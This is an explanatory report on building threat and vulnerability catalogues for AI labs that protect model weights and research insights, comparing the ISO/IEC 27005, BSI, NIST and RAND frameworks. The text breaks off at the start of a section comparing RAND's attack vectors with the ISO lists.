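# Threat and vulnerability catalogues for AI model weights and staff access

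## What a threat–vulnerability pair is and what an AI lab has to protect

A threat and vulnerability catalogue helps security teams find risks. It lists things that could harm an organisation (theft, fire, abuse of access rights) and, separately, weaknesses (an unlocked server room, old software, an account that nobody closed). The team pairs threats with weaknesses and, for each pair that makes sense, estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Standards bodies publish ready-made lists for organisations of any type. A laboratory that trains frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) can use the same method, but the same lists may not suit it, because its most valuable possessions include a model's weights, which are a very large file of numbers, and ideas that its researchers carry in their heads.

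### The basic terms

An asset is anything of value that needs protection, such as a weight file, a dataset or a login credential. The usual reference for the other terms is ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), which gives international guidance on managing information security risk. It defines a threat as the potential cause of a security incident that can damage a system or harm an organisation. A vulnerability is a weakness, in an asset or in a control, that a threat could exploit with bad consequences. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a lock, a policy, a piece of software or a weekly check.

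The words "or in a control" matter because a lab may have a careful procedure for closing accounts when people leave and still have the vulnerability if the procedure misses one internal tool. ISO/IEC notes that controls do not always have the effect their owners assume. So writing "leaver checklist" next to a weakness does not show that the weakness is gone.

Risk is the awkward term. The general definition in ISO/IEC 27005 is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is too abstract to fill in a spreadsheet with. A note beneath it is more usable: threats may exploit the vulnerabilities of an asset and thereby harm the organisation. Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa (2002), in *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems*, wrote much the same for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In their guide, risk depends on two quantities:

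*risk = f (likelihood that a threat exploits a vulnerability, impact if it does)*

They add that a source of threats poses no risk where it has no vulnerability to exploit. This is why each threat is paired with a vulnerability. A hostile intelligence service is a threat to every AI lab, but a lab has nothing to fix until it identifies a weakness the service could use. Controls act on different parts of the formula. Closing an old account removes the vulnerability. An alarm on unusual downloads leaves the account open but makes a successful theft less likely, or at least smaller.

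### The example from 2002

Stoneburner and colleagues included a short table headed "Vulnerability/Threat Pairs". In its first row, the vulnerability is "Terminated employees' system identifiers (ID) are not removed from the system", the threat-source is "Terminated employees", and the threat action is "Dialing into the company's network and accessing company proprietary data."

The table is titled as a list of pairs but has three columns, because NIST's guide splits the threat into who acts and what they do. The guide defines "threat" as the potential for a particular source to exploit a particular vulnerability, so the definition already includes the vulnerability. ISO/IEC 27005 treats a threat as separate from any vulnerability. Anyone who merges lists from both has to choose one meaning of "threat" first, or the same column will hold people in some rows and actions in others.

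The other rows show that threats and vulnerabilities don't match one to one. One weakness is a firewall that lets outsiders reach a server with an active guest account, and the table lists hackers, terminated employees, computer criminals and terrorists as the threat sources. Former employees therefore appear twice, with different weaknesses, and four kinds of attacker can exploit the same weakness. In another row, which has no attacker, a fire or a careless person sets off the water sprinklers in a data centre where no tarpaulins are in place to protect the equipment. Thirty threats and fifty vulnerabilities give 1,500 possible pairs, but most make no sense (a fire can't exploit a guest account, for example), so much of the work is discarding pairs.

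The leaver entry fits an AI lab almost unchanged, though "remote login" should replace the outdated reference to dialing in. The bigger problem is that "company proprietary data" could mean the weights of an unreleased model or last year's sales figures. The vulnerability is the same in both cases, but the impact is very different, and risk depends on impact as well as likelihood. A lab would do better to name the asset in every entry, so that each one lists a threat, a vulnerability and an asset.

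A catalogue can use the row as an illustration but should not cite it as current guidance. NIST withdrew the 2002 edition in September 2012 and replaced it with a first revision, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). The revision kept the basic elements of the earlier approach. When NIST announced it, it listed the key risk factors as threats, vulnerabilities, impact, and the likelihood that threats exploit weaknesses.

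### Starting from assets or starting from attackers

Pairing belongs to a style of work called asset-based assessment. PECB, a body that trains and certifies people in ISO standards, lists the activities that the previous edition of ISO/IEC 27005 set out. Applied to the leaver, they run like this:

1. Identify the assets. The lab lists a storage system that holds model weights.
2. Identify the threats. Someone without permission could copy the files.
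3. Identify the existing controls. Staff log in with a password and a hardware key, and managers report departures to the IT department.
4. Identify the vulnerabilities. Contractors' managers often forget to report, so some accounts stay open.
5. Identify the consequences. A former contractor could take the weights and run or sell the model.

Looking at controls before vulnerabilities stops the team from recording weaknesses it has already dealt with, and reveals controls that exist only on paper. The 2002 NIST guide has a longer process of nine steps, from describing the system to writing up the results, but it also starts with what the organisation has.

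According to PECB, the 2022 edition no longer spells out the five activities and instead describes two approaches. The new one, event-based assessment, starts at a higher level, with the sources of risk and the people and organisations they affect. The team asks who might attack, what they want, and whom they could use or harm to get it. For example, a foreign intelligence service that wants a working copy of a lab's best model could recruit a researcher, pressure a cloud supplier, or wait for a contractor to leave on bad terms. Each of these begins a risk scenario, which ISO/IEC defines as a sequence or combination of events leading from the initial cause to the unwanted consequence.

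Asset-based and event-based assessments give different results when an attacker can combine several small weaknesses. Suppose a lab has a contractor's forgotten account, an internal page that lists where the weights are stored, and a storage system that raises no alarm on large downloads. An asset-based assessment produces three threat–vulnerability pairs, and a busy team might rate each of them as moderate. An event-based assessment starts from the thief's goal and finds one path that uses all three weaknesses. Real attacks tend to follow paths like this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker will typically chain several techniques together. However, event-based work depends on how well the team understands its likely attackers, and it will not reliably find the forgotten account, so someone still has to go through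 the accounts.

Both approaches can produce scenarios, so a lab does not have to choose between them. Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the joint Australian and New Zealand edition, has an annex that puts examples of threats and vulnerabilities under the asset-based approach and "strategic scenarios" under the event-based one. Building a catalogue is therefore asset-based work, and it shares that approach's tendency to miss sequences of events.

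### Weights, training data and algorithmic insights

The first step is to list the assets. Like any other company, an AI lab owns laptops, payroll records and office buildings, which existing catalogues cover. Three of its other assets need more thought.

**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns during training, and they hold its capabilities. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight security supplies much of the field's vocabulary, concentrated on weights because they combine the expensive computing power, data and research that go into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these expenses and, by RAND's account, needs only enough computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture (its structure before training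 begins), which it may be possible to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the lab cannot take the weights back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral.

Frontier weights are hard to steal over a network partly because they run to terabytes. Sending one terabyte over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives a lab that monitors its outgoing traffic a fair chance of noticing. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the whole file, so the lab can keep the weights on a few servers and let staff reach them only through an interface that resists copying. Size gives less protection against a thief with physical access to the machine,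 since a few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

**Training data** are the text, images, code and other material from which a model learns. A thief who takes them still needs computing power and know-how to turn them into a model. The lab's control over the data is also weaker from the start because, as RAND observes, developers often scrape data from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators. The harm a theft does to the lab presumably depends on the dataset. Stealing a copy of public web pages saves a rival some collecting and cleaning, while stealing examples that the lab paid specialists to write gives the rival material it could not have downloaded. A catalogue that lists "training data" as a single asset will not distinguish between these cases.

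The literature has a gap on training data. RAND's 2024 study leaves the confidentiality of training data out of scope, and the 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues excludes raw datasets, though it includes new methods of cleaning and selecting data. Many of the attack techniques in both studies would also work on a dataset, but a team that copies its entries from these studies will have none written specifically for datasets.

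**Algorithmic insights** are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide them into methods for training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it efficiently. Citing earlier research on language models from 2012 to 2023, they report that such methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

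Stolen weights give a thief one model, ready to use, while a stolen insight helps with every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief can build models. The example in the RAND report is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more useful. If an adversary had stolen the method before its inventors published it, the adversary would have gained no model to run, but every model it trained later would have been better. A thief without data, engineers and computing power can do little with such an insight except sell it to someone who has them.

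Insights also take up almost no space, and workshop participants told RAND that some of the most valuable ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND names four properties that determine how exposed an insight is: how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept (code, slides, someone's memory), and whether outsiders can infer it from the product's behavior. RAND sees no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so the most valuable insights may be hard to protect. Starting at the second of its five security levels, RAND recommends banning weights from laptops, but a lab can't ban ideas from laptops while people are working on them.

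One insight may therefore need several entries in the catalogue. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer to talk. The 2002 entry on leavers covers the code and the document, but not what employees remember, which they still know after the IT department closes their accounts. The entry therefore works for weights and most training data, but insights need an additional one.

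### Attacker classes and security levels

A threat–vulnerability pair doesn't show how capable the attacker is. Anyone can get into an open account, but not everyone can tap a server's electromagnetic emissions, and a lab that defends equally against both is wasting money. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The figures for each class are upper bounds for a single operation.

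| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; for an insider, few resources and significant access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
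| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state support such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

Each class describes a type of operation, and one organisation can run operations of several classes. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A lab that is worried about a particular country therefore also has to judge how badly that country wants what the lab has. The classes are cumulative, so an operation in one class can do everything that operations in the weaker classes can.

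Five security levels match the five classes. A system at SL1 can likely stop OC1 attempts, one at SL2 can likely stop most OC2 attempts, and so on. The wording is weaker for SL5, where RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim the system stops most OC5 operations. Each level has a benchmark list of controls, which RAND describes as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later split the scale into separate levels for weights and insights, because a lab may reasonably want level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

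RAND places insiders, people with authorised access who could misuse it, in OC3 alongside criminal groups. A disgruntled researcher doesn't have a million dollars or a team of ten, but already has the access a criminal group would need to gain. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, though it concedes that the specific measures only partly overlap. The grouping is reasonable for setting a budget, but a catalogue entry should record whether "OC3" refers to an insider or an outside group. RAND's level 2 benchmark does not count insiders among its attackers, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

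Former employees fit the scale even less well. They are no longer authorised, but they still have access if their accounts work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which attacks each class could manage, and found that the risks from former employees, exposed passwords and misconfigured systems were rated feasible for every class, including OC1. They explain that such attacks take little skill and succeed mainly through the defender's lapses. A team therefore misreads the scale if it classes former employees as "insider, OC3" and delays dealing with them until it is ready for SL3.

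## Choosing a starting catalogue

A lab that knows its assets and likely attackers still needs a list of threats and a list of vulnerabilities to pair. Starting from published lists is safer than writing them from scratch, which would make the contents depend on who happened to take part. The team can cut, reword and add entries afterwards. The lists in ISO/IEC 27005, the international guidance, and those from the BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, deserve a close look. The two sources differ almost completely on what belongs in a catalogue, and neither contains an entry written for an AI model.

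### The lists in ISO/IEC 27005

*Exaples* [sic] *of threats*, a course handout from Tallinn University of Technology, reproduces the standard's lists but does not name the edition. The first list has 43 threats of eight types.

| Type of threat | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | 6 | Fire; destruction of equipment or media |
| Natural events | 5 | Flood; seismic phenomenon |
| Loss of essential services | 3 | Loss of power supply |
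| Disturbance due to radiation | 3 | Electromagnetic pulses |
| Compromise of information | 11 | Eavesdropping; theft of equipment; disclosure |
| Technical failures | 5 | Equipment failure; software malfunction |
| Unauthorised actions | 5 | Corruption of data; fraudulent copying of software |
| Compromise of functions | 5 | Abuse of rights; error in use |

The first four types account for 17 of the 43 entries. An AI lab can adopt these almost unchanged, because an AI data centre floods in the same way as any other. Theft and sabotage fall mostly under "compromise of information", "unauthorised actions" and "compromise of functions", which have 21 entries between them. These need more work, because each entry is only a few words long. "Remote spying" could mean a telescope pointed at a whiteboard or malware on a researcher's laptop, which need different controls. "Fraudulent copying of software"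 seems to refer to unlicensed programs, but a hurried team might well file model theft under it.

A separate table lists five human sources of threats, along with each one's motives and possible actions.

| Source | Motives | Some of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers | Challenge, ego, rebellion, status, money | Social engineering, break-ins |
| Computer criminals | Money; destroying, disclosing or altering information | Fraud, spoofing, bribery for information |
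| Terrorists | Blackmail, destruction, revenge, political gain, media coverage | Bombs, denial-of-service attacks |
| Industrial spies | Competitive advantage, economic espionage | Information theft, social engineering |
| Insiders | Curiosity, ego, intelligence, money, revenge, honest mistakes | Browsing proprietary information, fraud, sabotage |

Insiders have the longest row, with 14 of the 36 actions. The row usefully includes honest mistakes, since a team that thinks only about traitors will overlook the engineer who shares the wrong folder. The table has some gaps for an AI lab, though. State intelligence services have no row of their own. The nearest is industrial espionage, which lists "defence advantage" and "political advantage" as actions although they are motives. RAND's attacker classes separate state services from industrial spies, so a lab that uses those classes has to split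 the row. The insiders' motives include curiosity, revenge and greed but not conviction, so they don't cover an engineer who publishes a model because he believes everyone should have it. All five threat sources are human, so the table has no place for software that acts with its own login.

The vulnerability list is twice as long, with 85 entries of six types:

- **Hardware** (10 entries), such as unprotected storage, uncontrolled copying and sensitivity to voltage changes.
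- **Software** (23), such as wrong allocation of access rights, missing audit trails and well-known flaws.
- **Network** (10), such as unprotected communication lines and passwords that travel in clear text.
- **Personnel** (8), such as inadequate recruitment procedures and unsupervised work by cleaning staff.
- **Site** (4), such as an unstable power grid or a location that is prone to flooding.
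- **Organization** (30), such as missing procedures for registering and de-registering users, for reviewing access rights and for handling classified information.

The catalogue sorts weaknesses into types inconsistently. "Lack of physical protection of the building, doors and windows" appears under both site and software. Careless disposal of equipment counts as a hardware weakness, but throwing out a disk without erasing it counts as a software one. This inconsistency is a problem when a manager hands each type to a different team. The personnel type has only eight entries. Many other weaknesses that concern staff, such as contracts without security clauses or the absence of a disciplinary process, are under organization, so a human resources department that receives only the personnel entries will not see them.

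The wording is a more serious difficulty. Of the 85 vulnerabilities, 44 begin with the word "lack". Such an entry prompts the team to check whether a control exists, and a lab with a mature security department will answer that it does. For example, one entry is "lack of formal process for access right review". A lab may hold a quarterly review in which managers approve all the permissions on the screen without reading them. The formal process exists, so the team strikes out the entry, and the excess permissions stay. Since a weak control also counts as a vulnerability, the careless review belongs in the catalogue. A lab can keep these 44 entries as a checklist, but for each one it should also ask where the control fails.

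The handout has no column matching threats to vulnerabilities, so readers have to work out for themselves which of the 3,655 possible pairs make sense. A few are obvious. "Retrieval of recycled or discarded media" goes with disks that nobody erased. "Abuse of rights" goes with at least three weaknesses (wrongly allocated rights, no access review and no audit trail), and each would show up in a different way.

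### What changed between the 2018 and 2022 editions

A team that searches for the ISO lists online will often find the wrong edition. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security risk management* (2018), the third edition of the standard, lists threats in Annex C and vulnerabilities in Annex D, at about four pages each. The substance of these lists probably dates from 2011 or earlier, because the main changes from the 2011 edition, as given in the foreword, concern only references to another standard and the removal of an annex on definitions.

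ISO/IEC 27005:2018 rests on an asset-based method, but its introduction acknowledges that ISO/IEC 27001 no longer requires that method. ISO/IEC 27001 sets the requirements for an organisation's security management, while ISO/IEC 27005 only offers guidance on meeting them, so pairing threats with vulnerabilities was already optional in 2018.

The fourth edition (ISO, 2022) replaced the third in October 2022. It brought the terms into line with ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, introduced risk scenarios, and merged all the annexes into a single Annex A. The contents list that Standards Australia publishes for its identical edition shows separate headings for examples of threats and examples of vulnerabilities, followed by headings on methods for finding technical vulnerabilities and on "operational scenarios". An earlier heading in the annex, "Risk sources and desired end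 state", is the natural place for attackers and what they want. It comes before the annex divides into its two approaches, so a team can use it with either.

Neither edition has a heading for threat–vulnerability pairs, but either may still have a column of example threats beside the vulnerabilities, so a team should check its own copy before pairing them by hand. ISO describes the entries as examples and labels the annexes "informative", which means that they contain no requirements. Using every entry therefore doesn't show that a lab's catalogue is complete.

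The fourth edition of ISO/IEC 27005, from 2022, is still current. JIPDEC (2025), a Japanese organisation that reports on the responsible working group, listed it after the group's September 2025 meeting as a published standard with no revision in progress. Three related standards (ISO/IEC 27000, 27003 and 27004) were under revision at the time. On 9 July 2026 ISO registered a preliminary work item for a new edition of 27005, at stage 00.00, the first in its process. The proposed scope matches the 2022 text word for word. A lab building a catalogue now has no reason to wait for the new edition.

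ISO forbids reproducing the standard without written permission, except where implementing it requires this. A lab that intends to publish its catalogue or share it with other labs should write the entries in its own words, and it would have to rewrite most of them anyway.

### Germany's 47 elementary threats

The BSI's system, IT-Grundschutz (roughly "basic IT protection"), instead consists of ready-made modules for typical parts of an organisation, such as a firewall, a file server, an office or a data centre. Each module comes with security requirements. The BSI has already assessed the risks for anything with normal protection needs, so for most of their systems, most organisations can look up the module and meet its requirements without analysing threats and vulnerabilities themselves. The list of threats is for the remaining cases.

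The list used to be far longer. Entries from an older BSI catalogue survive in English. One of them, *T 1.2 Failure of the IT system*, refers to related entries on human error, technical failure and deliberate action. Sabotage, one of the deliberate actions, is numbered T 5.102, so the numbering in that chapter alone ran past a hundred. The entries were also very concrete. *T 2.5 Inadequate or non-existent maintenance* gives as examples emergency power batteries that have lost their capacity, fire extinguishers that have lost their pressure, and a laser printer that overheats.

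ISO/IEC 27005 would class missing maintenance as a vulnerability, not a threat. The BSI took a similar view when it distilled the many specific threats in its modules into 47 "elementary" ones. It deliberately left out those that mainly describe a missing or inadequate security measure, because they point to a danger only indirectly. It wanted a list that suits risk analysis, names no products, avoids specific technologies as far as possible and remains compatible with international catalogues. The two catalogues complement each other rather well, because the missing measures that the BSI left out make up more than half of ISO's vulnerabilities.

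The 47 threats still include three vulnerabilities: "software vulnerabilities or errors", "bad planning or lack of adaption" and "lack of resources". Anyone who merges the two lists should move these three to the vulnerability column, or the catalogue will contain pairs in which one weakness is listed as exploiting another.

Most of the BSI's list is similar to ISO's, including fire, water, dust, power failure, eavesdropping and theft of devices. The BSI lacks ISO's table of attackers and motives, but it has separate threats for abuse of authorisations, identity theft, social engineering, unauthorised entry to premises, and "coercion, extortion or corruption". The last treats an employee as someone an outsider can pressure. The ISO table lists blackmail and bribery among the things insiders might do, which leaves it unclear who is blackmailing whom. The BSI's entry is more useful for a lab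 whose researchers may attract the interest of foreign intelligence services.

Each BSI entry also has a longer text with a description and examples. In *Threats Catalogue*, an English version, the entry on major events in the neighbourhood, such as street festivals and demonstrations, describes a violent demonstration near a computing centre. A demonstrator climbed through a window left open on a side street and stole hardware containing important data. The example includes a threat, a vulnerability and an asset, whereas the heading alone might suggest only traffic jams.

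The English version has only 46 entries and lacks the newest, on harmful side effects of IT-based attacks. It also lists a threat called "Reputation of Actions", where the translator evidently meant "repudiation". The German heading is *Abstreiten von Handlungen*, the denial of actions, as when an administrator claims that somebody else used his account.

### Filtering the list by what a threat damages

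The BSI marks each of its 47 elementary threats with one or more of the letters C, I and A, for confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping it usable). Fire has only an A, espionage has only a C, and malicious software has all three. A lab that mainly fears theft might be tempted to work through only the 28 threats that carry a C.

Selecting only the threats marked C, for confidentiality, would be a mistake, because the letters record only direct effects. The BSI explains this with its entry on fire. Rescue work during a fire could leave confidential papers where strangers can read them, but this effect is indirect, so the entry gets no C. Power failure gets no C either. Yet *Threats Catalogue* describes how energy suppliers kept the schedule of rolling blackouts secret during the Californian power crisis of 2001, because the blackouts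 shut off alarm systems and surveillance cameras, which would have helped burglars who knew the times. A power failure could also help an attacker copy files from a guarded room, and a team that had filtered for C would have discarded that entry.

The letters are a reasonable way to decide what to look at first. But before discarding the other 19 threats, the team should check whether each one could disable a control that protects something secret.

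### How the BSI turns the list into a risk analysis

The ISO lists come with little instruction on how to turn them into a finished analysis, and the 2018 edition states that it provides no specific method. The BSI's Standard 200-3 of October 2017 provides one and illustrates each step with two fictional companies. The BSI wrote it for organisations that already use IT-Grundschutz and accepts that a different method may suit others better, but a lab can use the procedure without adopting the whole system.

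An asset needs its own analysis if it has high or very high protection needs in confidentiality, integrity or availability, if no module describes it adequately, or if the organisation uses it in a setting that the modules do not foresee. Unreleased model weights meet the first condition at any frontier lab and may well meet the others.

Before the four steps begin, the organisation defines what it will examine, lists its applications, systems and rooms, rates their protection needs, assigns modules where they fit, and checks which requirements it already meets. It groups similar assets, so 130 identical office computers, for example, do not each need their own analysis. By then, management must also have adopted a policy that states when an analysis is compulsory, who owns each risk, what level of risk is acceptable, and how soon the team must repeat the analysis.

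1. **Draw up the threats for each asset.** The team goes through the elementary threats and then looks for additional ones.
2. **Classify the risks.** For each threat the team estimates how often it is likely to occur and how much damage it would do, and reads the risk category off a matrix.
3. **Treat the risks.** The organisation can avoid a risk by giving up the activity, reduce it with further controls, transfer it (to an insurer, for example) or accept it.
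4. **Consolidate.** The team fits the new controls into the existing security plan.

The first step largely replaces the pairing used in other methods. The team gives each threat one of three grades. A threat is *directly relevant* if it can act on the asset and therefore needs treatment. It is *indirectly relevant* if it can act on the asset but adds nothing to a more general threat already on the list. Otherwise it is *not relevant*. In the BSI's example, the asset is a server's operating system. Failure of devices is directly relevant. Fire is only indirectly relevant and doesn't need a separate entry, because an operating system has no defence against fire and the result would be a failed device, which the team has already covered.

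Suppose a lab applies this to the software that schedules its training runs. Software flaws and abuse of authorisations are directly relevant. Fire and flood are excluded for the same reason as in the BSI's example, though the team will include both when it assesses the building. Somebody could also coerce the scheduler's administrator, but a team looking only at the software could miss that threat. A team that assesses technical assets one by one can therefore produce a catalogue that omits bribed or deceived employees. The BSI's published extracts for a virtualisation server and a database at RECPLAST, one of its fictional companies, list 17 and 21 threats, and neither includes coercion or social engineering.

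For threats that do not belong to a particular device, such as breaches of law, the BSI has the team add the whole organisation under examination to the list of assets. The team then assigns these threats to the organisation or to a business process. A lab should treat all threats that work through people the same way, and perhaps add "research staff" as an asset too.

After the elementary threats, the BSI suggests identifying additional ones in a brainstorming session with security officers, administrators, users and outside experts. The session should have a clear task, a time limit and a security expert as moderator. At RECPLAST, the participants notice that employees' relatives and other visitors sometimes have access to the company's rooms and could tamper with equipment or information. This is a special case of two elementary threats on manipulation, but listing it separately makes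 it easier to find a specific control. They also note that a network switch in the production area could suffer physical damage. They find no new threats to the database, but conclude that two existing ones, software flaws and abuse of authorisations, need stronger controls than the standard requirements provide. They leave that point for the third step.

The BSI chose the 47 threats to be complete in typical scenarios, and it advises teams not to spend time searching for a 48th. It also says that looking for additional threats is especially important where no module fits the asset or the setting is unusual. Both points apply to an AI lab, which will need many new entries, but most will be specific versions of existing threats, as tampering by visitors is a version of manipulation. The BSI asks teams to report any new general threat they discover so that it can extend the catalogue.

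In the second step, the team classifies each risk based on the controls that the organisation has already put in place or planned. After the third step, it classifies each risk again with the additional controls included, and the difference between the two results is the expected effect of those controls. Both classifications are estimates. The BSI writes that only the organisation itself can judge the damage, that estimating the frequency requires specialists, and that published statistics may not transfer because they were collected for another purpose. The warning about statistics applies more strongly to AI labs than to a plastics company because the labs have very few of their own.

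### Which list to start from

The table compares the catalogues on the points that matter most when choosing one. It includes the 2002 NIST example because that example lists actual threat-vulnerability pairs.

| Catalogue | Entries | Pairs or lists | Coverage of people | Coverage of AI | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27005 lists as given by TalTech | 43 threats, 85 vulnerabilities | Separate lists | Five human sources with motives; eight personnel weaknesses | None | Course handout | Undated |
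| ISO, fourth edition, Annex A | Examples only | Separate headings; also scenarios | Risk sources and what they want | No heading for it | Current voluntary guidance | 2022 |
| BSI, elementary threats | 47 threats | Threats only, with a few weaknesses among them | Coercion, social engineering, abuse of authorisations; no motives | None | Guidance; BSI accepts other methods | 2017 |
| Stoneburner and colleagues | A short table | Pairs | Hackers, former employees and others | None | Withdrawn in 2012 | 2002 |

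The NIST table is too short to build on, but it is the best model for the layout of an entry.

ISO/IEC 27005 lists both threats and vulnerabilities in one vocabulary, and security staff and auditors in most countries know it. Its list of vulnerabilities is the longest in these sources and covers the mundane organisational failures that engineering teams tend to forget. Its drawbacks are that the wording is terse, many entries merely record a missing document, and it gives no guidance on which threats to pair with which vulnerabilities.

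The BSI has a better list of threats. It is tidier, it includes descriptions and examples, and its grades of relevance let a team drop most of the irrelevant threats before pairing the rest with vulnerabilities. Instead of using a vulnerability list, the team checks which requirements in the BSI's modules are unmet. This works well for firewalls and file servers, but an AI lab's most valuable assets have no module, so the team has no requirements to check and therefore no weaknesses to pair with the threats.

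A third option is to start with the attack techniques that RAND collected for model weights and, in the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for algorithmic insights. These fit an AI lab far better than anything from ISO or the BSI. But they cover only the theft of those two kinds of asset, so they leave out fire, risks to the payroll system, and flooding, even though a burst pipe can destroy a training cluster.

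Combining the three catalogues is probably the most sensible choice. The BSI's 47 elementary threats can form the threat column, once the team has moved the three misplaced weaknesses to the vulnerability column. ISO's vulnerabilities can form the rest of that column, and for each one the team can also ask where the control fails. RAND's attacker classes can replace ISO's table of human sources, though the team should keep ISO's motives and add conviction as another. RAND's attack techniques then supply the detail for weights and insights, as specific versions of general threats such as espionage or theft.

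After the three moves, the combined lists contain 44 threats and 88 vulnerabilities, or 3,872 possible pairs for each asset. Grading the threats first reduces the number of pairs the team has to write up. If 15 threats are directly relevant to an asset and each has four plausible weaknesses, the team has 60 pairs, which a few people can write up in a week or two. Both 15 and four are illustrative, but the BSI's own extracts list 17 threats for a server and 21 for a database, which suggests that 15 is about right.

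The entries a lab borrows will go out of date. ISO recommends a long review cycle for changes in the organisation's circumstances, assets and attackers, and a shorter one for updating individual scenarios and their controls. The published catalogues change more slowly than either. The BSI's 47 threats predate the wide use of large language models, and the next edition of ISO/IEC 27005 has barely reached the proposal stage. The lab's own additions will therefore have to cover most new developments in AI. It helps to record the source catalogue and edition beside each borrowed entry. When a new edition appears, the team can then compare the two editions line by line and see which of its entries have changed.

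## Listing the threats to model weights

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so a team should find all the copies before it lists the ways to steal them. In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND considered five environments in which a lab has to protect a model:

- **Training**, where the lab produces the weights.
- **Research**, where staff adjust or study a large trained model. RAND leaves out research on smaller models.
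- **Internal deployment**, where the lab uses the model for its own work.
- **Public API** (application programming interface), where customers' software sends prompts over the internet. Some customers also receive the likelihoods of possible next words, or train the model further on their own examples.
- **On-premises deployment**, where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

Weights used in research are hard to protect because popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need to read all the weights. Customers of the public API never have access to the weights, but strangers can send as many prompts as their accounts allow. On-premises deployment stores the weights at the customer's site. RAND's benchmark for security level 3 requires that no third-party service have access to the weights, and it is hard to see how a lab could meet that condition while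 a customer runs the model, unless the hardware keeps the weights encrypted even from the customer.

A lab will probably have other copies too. Some are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copy, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't secured them properly. Others are accidental, such as checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved during training) that stay on a disk long after the run ends, or a temporary copy that a researcher made and forgot. RAND's examples come from outside AI but apply easily to weights. Uber kept backups of user data in a less secure testing environment, where attackers found them. Thieves stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held records on 17.5 million people.

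A checkpoint from the first days of training is probably worth little, while one from the last days may be nearly as capable as the finished model and may lack the later training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The inventory should therefore record how far training had got when each checkpoint was saved, as well as each copy's location, owner and deletion date. At level 2, RAND expects a lab either to prevent copies that break its storage rules or to search its network for them regularly. At level 3, RAND expects the lab to keep weights in a few centrally managed places and let no more than 20 people make copies.

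### How RAND compiled its list

RAND collected possible attack vectors, its term for distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, from published literature and interviews with 32 experts (the study's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialists in insider threats.

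RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. Without such evidence, a vector could still qualify if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, as with several attacks specific to AI. It could also qualify if several experts testified that real attacks had taken place in secret, as with a few techniques used by intelligence services. Where RAND had no direct evidence, it gave similar cases. Requiring examples is also sensible for a lab's own catalogue, because a manager who doubts an entry can ask for its example. The exception for secret attacks is harder to copy, since few labs can question people who know about them.

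The result is 38 vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- bypassing the main security system (3)
- attacks specific to AI (5)
- unusual access to data or networks (3)
- physical access (7)
- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, meaning attacks that work by influencing people (5)

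RAND does not claim that the list is exhaustive. The list leaves out attacks that are rarely part of a theft, such as poisoning the training data.

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two catalogues of attack techniques: ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for AI. Both influenced RAND's list, but RAND did not adopt their structure because it wanted to concentrate on the theft of weights and avoid extra terminology for readers outside the security industry. This makes the list easier for managers to read, but a security team that already labels its alerts with ATT&CK codes will have to add the codes to the list itself.

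Most of RAND's real-world examples involve governments, banks and software companies, because few people have stolen a frontier model. The closest cases it cites are two leaks. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral that came close to GPT-4 in performance leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the second leak. Both models are now far behind the frontier. RAND doesn't discuss how the files got out, and it doesn't include either case among its examples for the 38 vectors. A team that wants to cite one as evidence for a particular weakness needs to establish the cause first.

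### Comparing the vectors with the ISO lists

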